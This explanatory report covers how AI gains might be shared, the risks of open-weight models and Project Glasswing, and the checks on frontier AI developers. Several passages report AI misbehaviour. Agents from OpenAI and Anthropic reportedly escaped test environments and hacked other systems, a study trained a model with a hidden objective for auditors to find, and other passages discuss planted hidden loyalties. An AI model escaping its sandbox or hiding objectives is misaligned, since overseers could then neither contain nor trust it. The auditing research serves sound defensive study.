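Most countries will get their AI from abroad. They can still gain a great deal from low prices, free chatbots and open-weight models. A clinic with no doctor might benefit more from a free AI medical assistant than a well-staffed hospital in Boston would. But the profits, and most of the tax on them, go abroad.

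Call centres and other outsourcing businesses in the Philippines employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned roughly $38 billion. If foreign clients replaced those workers with American AI, the money that had paid their wages would go to companies that the Philippines could hardly tax. Even rich countries struggle to tax such companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies' digital revenue the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

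Trammell and Patel expect full automation to create a deeper problem for poor countries. These countries have tended to catch up by bringing foreign machines and methods to workers who were not yet very productive, which would no longer work if machines didn't need workers. Natural resources would be a weak substitute for most countries, because resource owners receive only about 5 percent of world income, and many of them are foreign.

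These countries would still share in a catastrophe. If one of them stood to gain 2 from faster AI while the leading country gained 5, and both would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the country gaining 2 would accept a risk of at most about 2 percent, but it would have no say in the decision.

### Towns with data centres

Data centres create a similar mismatch within rich countries. People everywhere can use the AI, while neighbours live with the noise, water use and backup generators. Data centres can also raise electricity costs over a much wider area. The independent monitor of PJM, a power market covering 13 states and Washington, DC, attributed $9.3 billion of its capacity costs for 2025–26 to data centres. Capacity costs are payments to power plants for being available when demand peaks. The $9.3 billion works out to about $140 per person in the area, though businesses pay part of it.

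On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reported that opponents cited utility bills, water and air pollution.

Some places benefit from hosting data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres supplied up to 31 percent of local government revenue in one of five areas studied, but under 1 percent in another. A town can get a larger share of the gains by making developers pay for new power lines and by taxing their equipment, but developers may then choose a town that asks for less.

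### Competition and taxes

Competition is the simplest way to share the gains, because it lowers prices for customers without any new government programme. It worked well in the $10 example above. But low prices are little help to someone who has lost all their income, and more competitors may also make the race more dangerous.

Trammell and Patel instead want a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally agreed by all countries. They accept that it would slow growth by discouraging saving. They also expect capital to move more easily once it no longer needs skilled workers nearby. If two countries start with equal capital and investors put all new money into the one with lower taxes, that country will eventually have twice as much capital as the other. This takes about ten years if investments earn 5 percent a year, and less than a year if they earn 100 percent. Trammell and Patel particularly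 favour taxing large inheritances, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

Albrecht argues that a capital tax would hurt workers even if every country adopted it. If savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax on returns means investments have to earn 10 percent, so nobody builds the machines that would earn 6 or 8 percent. With fewer machines to work with, workers produce less and employers pay them less.

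This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages become a smaller share of income. If workers received only 5 percent of income, a 20 percent tax on the other 95 percent would raise 19 percent of income. Even if the tax halved capital income, it would raise 9.5 percent of the original total. Payments from that revenue could be worth more to workers than all their wages. Governments could also tax spending, which discourages saving less than a tax on capital income does, or land, which nobody can move abroad. But Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the 5 percent of income those resources currently generate.

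### Public funds and the windfall clause

A government could also own part of the industry on everyone's behalf. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large American companies hand over 2.5 percent of their value each year, payable in shares, to a fund that would pay every adult citizen. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years.

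Payments from a public fund would be small at today's values. A tenth of Anthropic, which went public at almost $2 trillion, would be worth a little under $600 per American. Spending 3 percent of that each year would pay each person less than $18. The fund therefore works mainly as insurance in case AI profits become far larger. It also gives the government a financial reason to let developers move fast, and possibly enough shareholder votes to influence them.

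*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The promise costs little when such profits seem unlikely, so companies might agree to it more readily than to a tax on profits they already have. In one illustrative version, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, a company earning $2.4 trillion would give away about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

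Because the rate rises with profits, the clause would reduce the reward for total dominance more than the reward for staying in business. That could make a developer slightly more cautious, which a flat profits tax would not do. But a company could move profits into affiliates that had not signed, and a dominant company might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise. Such limits can also change. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company.

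### Payment for data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that the people who produce information receive part of the gains. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would form organisations that negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses of their data. A whole profession has much more bargaining power than a single writer, who has almost none because a model can learn nearly as much without that writer's work.

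Vincent and colleagues think this would also protect the supply of new knowledge. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. If AI companies can extract the value of a news investigation without paying, fewer people will fund the next one, and only organisations powerful enough to profit from information directly will keep producing it.

Group legal action has already led to payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over books it had copied from pirate libraries. But the judge had ruled that training on legally bought books was fair use, so the authors' strongest claim was about how Anthropic got the books.

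Payments to ordinary users would probably be tiny. If AI companies split $5 billion a year among a billion people, each would receive $5. Licensing fees could also strengthen the largest developers, which can afford them more easily than newcomers. Joint bargaining by sellers can look like a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities for clear legal protection. A developer that could train mainly on data generated by its own models would have less need to bargain.

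### Founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. If they owned 10 percent of it between them, the gifts would be worth about $160 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, or roughly $20 for everyone on Earth. The money could do far more good than an equal split would if the founders directed it to the poorest people or to neglected diseases, but they would decide who received it.

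The pledges share the founders' wealth but leave them in control of the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the founders can give away the shares and still hold a majority of votes on almost all company decisions, because a single special share carries those votes.

Earlier pledges by billionaires have also been slow to produce gifts. In 2010, 57 wealthy American individuals and couples signed the Giving Pledge, promising to donate at least half their fortunes during their lives or in their wills. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, found that only one couple among the living signers had donated at least half their fortune.

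## What happens when powerful AI is widely available

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, change it and keep a copy. This spreads the benefits, but it also helps the few people who want to do harm.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one only through luck.

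A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Almost everyone would still refuse to destroy a city, but a small minority would do it out of hatred, for extortion or because of a delusion. Bostrom finds it plausible that there would be hundreds of them. The threat of punishment would not stop the people he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

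Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless present conditions change enough. Today, states can't reliably stop every small group that plans an attack, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation Bostrom means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

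The danger depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could release a disease that killed billions, one successful attack anywhere would be a global catastrophe.

In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom's example, where the data would have shown no trend until the day of the discovery.

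### Many users or one controller

If 10,000 people or groups can use a dangerous technology, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = 63 percent

With only five users, the chance is 0.05 percent. But whoever restricts access might abuse the power that comes with it, which adds a different danger:

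| Who has the technology | Chance that each causes a disaster | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Five users | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| One controller | 5% | 5% |
| Five controllers | 5% | 23% |

If a single controller has a 5 percent chance of abusing the technology, it is 100 times as dangerous as the five users, though still much safer than the 10,000. Wide access would be safer than this controller if fewer than about 510 users had the technology, or if each of the 10,000 had less than about a 1 in 195,000 chance of causing a disaster. Five controllers seem more likely than one to include an abuser, but the other four might be able to stop it.

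These figures treat every disaster as equally bad. The 10,000 users would cause one disaster on average. If a controller's abuse led to lasting rule by a few people, and that was 20 times as bad as a disaster caused by one user, wide access and concentrated control would have the same expected harm. If a single user could start a pandemic that killed billions, wide access could easily be worse.

The users' chances of causing a disaster are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a defence stops all of them, and that each has a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster if it fails. The average chance per user is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63 to 43 percent. Imitation has the opposite effect, because one successful attack could give other people the idea.

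Reducing the number of dangerous people may do little to lower the risk. Halving the 10,000 users would lower it from 63 to 39 percent, but halving a group of 100,000 would lower it only from almost 100 to 99 percent. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by just 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how few attackers a future technology would require.

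### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

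Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing a model like Claude Mythos. The independent developer Simon Willison supports the decision to restrict access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If other models are equally good at this, restricting Mythos protects people much less.

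In the first month, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. But by late May, open-source developers, who are often volunteers, had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

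By November, Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Its public ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, checked 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

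The ledger probably misses some fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard when the ledger showed 202. But his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) also reports that Claude exaggerated the danger, rating 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws.

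Early access therefore helps most when defenders have the staff to use it, and the advantage is temporary. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, anyone could have a model as good as April's Mythos Preview between August 2026 and February 2027. Volunteers who haven't fixed their software by then would face attackers with equally good tools.

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is available to the public with safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. This arrangement lets far more people benefit, but it works only while Anthropic controls the computers that run the model.

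### Twice as many known flaws

Security researchers had recorded 100,222 software flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to VulnCheck. Another count puts the total at 97,664, about twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Project Glasswing accounts for only about 0.5 percent of the year's total, so the surge depended little on access to Mythos.

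Software companies are also fixing far more flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 that year by November. A year earlier, the company was averaging about 100 a month.

Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. That share has stayed steady, but it yields more exploited flaws as the total grows, since 1.4 percent of 48,150 is about 670 and 1.4 percent of 100,222 is about 1,400. The number of rapid attacks barely changed in the first half of the year. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, according to The Next Web.

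Flaws found with AI were no more likely than other flaws to be dangerous in practice. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Garrity concluded that AI was, for now, more likely to help defenders than attackers. But the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation had fallen from 120 to 80 days, leaving defenders less time to install fixes.

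CyberScoop warned in July that it was too early to expect exploitation to stay low, because the largest AI search programmes had started only in April and May. The counts also leave out flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept secret.

### What a biology trial found

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses, with help from AI models or with only the internet.

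In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. It was also too small to detect rare successes, which matter most in Bostrom's argument. If 10,000 users each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and AI doubled that chance, the probability of at least one disaster would rise from 63 to 86 percent, but a trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss the change.

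Biology may also favour attackers more than software does. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine needs months of testing and manufacturing. Garrity's conclusion about software therefore doesn't apply to biological weapons.

### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block users and add safeguards later. Once it publishes the weights, users can train the safeguards away and nobody can recall the copies, so it has to remove dangerous abilities before release.

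In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

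A small effect is unsurprising, because hacking draws on general programming skill. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skill came directly from its ability to understand and change complex software. A developer could remove much more of its hacking skill only by making the model worse at ordinary programming.

Filtering may work better for biology, which depends more on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text). But they could still use dangerous information included in their prompts, so a model with access to a search engine might be able to look up what it never learned.

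### The case for openness

The harm from publishing a model depends on what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call the added risk "marginal risk". If search engines and closed models already give an attacker the same help, keeping the weights secret prevents little harm and denies everyone else the benefits. Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of software flaws, although they are worse than Mythos at exploiting those flaws.

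Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can examine the model's internals, look for hidden loyalties and repeat one another's experiments without the developer's permission. This access partly addresses Schneier's complaint that Anthropic expects people to trust it. But outsiders can learn little about the training data from published weights, and nothing about stronger models the developer keeps for itself.

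Customers who rely on closed models can lose them suddenly. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it for some organisations in the United States after the government approved this and lifted its export controls. A foreign bank running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have needed that approval. Wide availability also makes it harder for a small group to gain exclusive access, which could help it stage a coup.

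Releasing open-weight models spreads power less than it may appear to. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a government or company with a million chips can run far more copies of an open-weight model than a village clinic can. Most people would still rent computing power from a few suppliers. The makers of these models can also stop releasing new ones, although nobody can take back those already released.

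### When publishing every discovery would end the race

Publishing research could reduce the pressure to rush. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. They all have the same knowledge, so none can get ahead, and each has an equal chance of winning the prize however fast it works.

The hazard externality also disappears. With three developers, extra research by one moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same extra research by all three would. That brings the developer's payoff forward by a third as much and adds a third as much hazard. Each developer therefore faces the same tradeoff between speed and danger as the whole industry, and would slow down exactly as much as under a common rule.

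In practice, publication would fall short of this. Developers could keep some research private, and any delay would give the publisher a head start. By Gan's formula, waiting three months would raise its odds of beating a given rival by about 25 percent. Foreign rivals could also use the published discoveries, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. The model also doesn't include a way to make everyone publish, even though a developer could gain by reading its rivals' discoveries and hiding its own.

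The catastrophe in Gan's result is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't cover misuse by people who read the research. Publishing methods carries less risk of misuse than publishing weights, because an attacker with only the methods would still need enough chips to train a model. Developers could reduce the danger further by sharing discoveries only with each other, though spies could still steal them and outsiders could copy some abilities through distillation.

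### Policing everyone or building defences

Bostrom thinks that if a black ball appeared, the world might need policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and a global authority able to restrain states. He imagines everyone wearing a device around their neck with cameras and microphones, and AI alerting officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Building such a system would take years, but there might be only days or hours to respond to a newly discovered danger.

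A system like this would be one of the most extreme concentrations of power ever created. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to replace it. He doesn't conclude that the benefits would outweigh these dangers. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it, and developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against.

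In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up defensive technologies that do not give anyone power over the people they protect. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow the spread of a disease, whether natural or deliberately released, without anyone having to monitor people. Buterin also favours earlier detection of outbreaks and more secure software.

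Good enough defences could reduce the risk from wide access. If they stopped 95 percent of attempts in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 users causes a disaster would fall from 63 percent to about 5 percent, the same as the single controller's. But there may be no good defence against some weapons, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons could be one example.

Buterin accepts that defence might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so these bodies could not favour one company or country.

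Societies can also prepare for attacks that succeed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling who builds dangerous AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows. It recommends measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. For a hospital facing cyberattacks, that could mean police who can trace the attackers, software that staff update quickly, and backups that let surgeons keep operating. The same preparation would help if whoever controlled the strongest AI turned hostile, since a hospital with working backups is harder to shut down.

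## Rules and checks on those who control the strongest AI

Working backups limit the damage after someone misuses AI, but other people might be able to stop a developer's leaders before they misuse it. Even with only two or three developers, control could be divided if enough people could refuse those leaders without losing their own positions. In late 2026, trustees, outside evaluators and governments all have some power to restrain these leaders, though much of it depends on the leaders' consent.

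### Founders and trustees at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but the people who buy them can't outvote the company's founders. A single special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the seven co-founders decide by majority vote how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders, including the other three founders. Each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6 percent of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven control about 61 percent when they agree.

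The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. The founders' votes decide the other three seats, two of which go to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The directors it elects could, because they form a majority of the board.

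| Decision | Four of the seven founders | The trust | Public shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling Anthropic to a rival | Can block it | Can block it through its directors | Can't block it |
| A shareholder proposal to spend less on safety | Can block it | Has no vote | Can't pass it alone |
| Releasing a model before testing is complete | Have no shareholder vote | Can block it through its directors | Have no vote |
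| Dismissing Dario Amodei | Have no shareholder vote | Can bring it about through its directors | Have no vote |

Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, which takes time. The trust gives trustees advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But a new model could be doing research inside the company long before anyone proposed releasing it.

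Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust whose trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The design also lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders opposed.

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried considers this "kill switch" an advantage, because trustees who can lose their power have a reason to compromise. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes the precedent that worries him. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's refused to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights.

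Fried made that argument before the founders' special share became public. If the share counts in a vote to change the trust, investors can no longer remove the trust's powers without the founders, and the founders would need some investors to reach a large majority. The trust elects directors through a separate share that it holds. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules if someone who wasn't bound by Anthropic's mission obtained that share.

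A founder can lose their vote on the founders' special share for reasons that include leaving the company or selling too many shares. The special share begins to lose its power once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. With three left, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the votes. KSL reports that directors would serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' control ends. Staggered terms would slow both a hostile takeover and an attempt by shareholders to replace a reckless board.

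Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the public good. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not others who fear that the company's AI might kill them. In a listed company as large as Anthropic, the shareholders suing must together own at least $2 million of stock.

### The OpenAI Foundation's veto

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions. On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust, because the committee can stop a release directly. Investors also have no power to cancel the arrangement. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated it in 2025, oversee the Foundation's commitments, but Fried thinks OpenAI might ask them to loosen the terms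 if its structure made it hard to sell shares.

The committee could block managers from releasing a model that had failed a test for deception, but it would have no obvious say over a price rise. Its power would be less clear if a president ordered a model that put presidential orders above the law, since managers might present this as an ordinary government contract. It could not veto a secret instruction to plant a hidden loyalty in a model if nobody told it about the instruction.

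Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried says Altman selected the current board. The same people would therefore have to restrain a strategy many of them had helped approve.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority to dismiss CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, but that was not enough to keep him out. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. The directors most concerned about safety left. If AI did most of the research, employees would have less power both to overrule a board and to stop an executive who ignored one.

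### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

Directors and trustees depend heavily on what managers tell them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

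METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons section in one of Anthropic's risk reports, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

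In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). This is still a considerable change from June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol.

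Because models change quickly, a report that comes out three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced. Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, also found that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worried about developers choosing their own evaluators.

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, only weeks after Amodei had called for slower progress, but it could only publish the finding. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei compared the company to a driver who could go 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 and spend the time on safety. Embedded evaluators could help outsiders check how fast Anthropic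 is moving, but the company would still decide whether to slow down.

### What bank examiners can do that AI evaluators can't

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that this works in banking because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. American regulators can also remove a bank's executives or order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. METR has no such powers, and Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

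Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent while working beside people who earn far more. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that a poorly paid evaluator with the same skills will eventually apply for one. METR has relied on donations instead of fees from developers, which removes one conflict of interest but not the attraction of better-paid jobs at those developers.

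Staffing is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He would still rather have them there than not.

Legal powers help only if officials use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. An AI regulator could make the same mistake and have much less time to correct it.

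The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggests copying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act makes managers assess their controls over financial reporting and requires many public companies to have an independent auditor check that assessment. A version for AI could cover the systems that monitor a developer's agents. Executives who knowingly signed false reports could face prosecution, as they can for false financial statements.

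The Enron case also shows why an auditor's other income matters. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling many such services to companies they audit. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in a partnership to expand independent AI assessments. An Accenture business is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. A similar rule for AI might stop a firm from evaluating its business partner's models.

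Audits for investors would still leave people outside the company exposed to harm. Shareholders want to know whether an accident could ruin the company, but they have less reason to demand protection for everyone else.

### What European and American law can stop

The European Union has the strongest public powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

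For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. A developer might risk the fine if it expected a month's lead to be worth more. Exclusion from the European market would cost the company more than the fine, at $10 billion a year if a fifth of its revenue came from Europe.

Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The cases could show whether the law covers what developers do before release. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's power, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

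If those lawyers are right, the EU could keep a dangerous model from European customers but could do little to stop its developer from using it privately to build a stronger one. The law also excludes AI systems made only for military use. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, and European lawmakers can weaken the law.

American law gives officials more information about AI developers than control over them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The act also protects employees who report certain dangers, which could help expose a plan that executives had hidden from their board.

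California can't use its AI act to block a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. New York adopted a similar law with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws. The White House accord includes a promise of independent audits but adds no legal penalties.

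### Safeguards against a power grab

Safety rules may miss a model that works exactly as a would-be dictator wants. Forethought therefore recommends separate protections against people who abuse their control of AI. One is to audit models for hidden loyalties by examining the training data and code as well as the finished system.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues show how much an auditor's access to a model can matter. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. However, the trainers wanted the auditors to have a fair chance, whereas a chief executive planting a secret loyalty in a model would try to mislead them.

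If each audit had a 60 percent chance of finding such a loyalty, at least one of three independent audits would find it 94 percent of the time. If all three relied on the same doctored training records, they might do no better than one. Forethought also wants security strong enough to stop senior executives from secretly changing a model. For example, a developer could require approval from two separate teams and keep records that no executive could delete.

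Another safeguard is to train AI to refuse to help people stage coups, evade the developer's security, or give its successors hidden loyalties. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the document does not fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialised models, and Anthropic can retrain any of its models. Refusal is therefore a strong check only if outsiders can verify which rules each deployed version follows.

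During a disputed election, an AI that obeyed every presidential order might enable a coup, while one that refused a lawful order might obstruct the elected government. A narrower rule could require the AI to pause and alert a court when officials gave conflicting orders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests a supplier offering such a model could lose government business.

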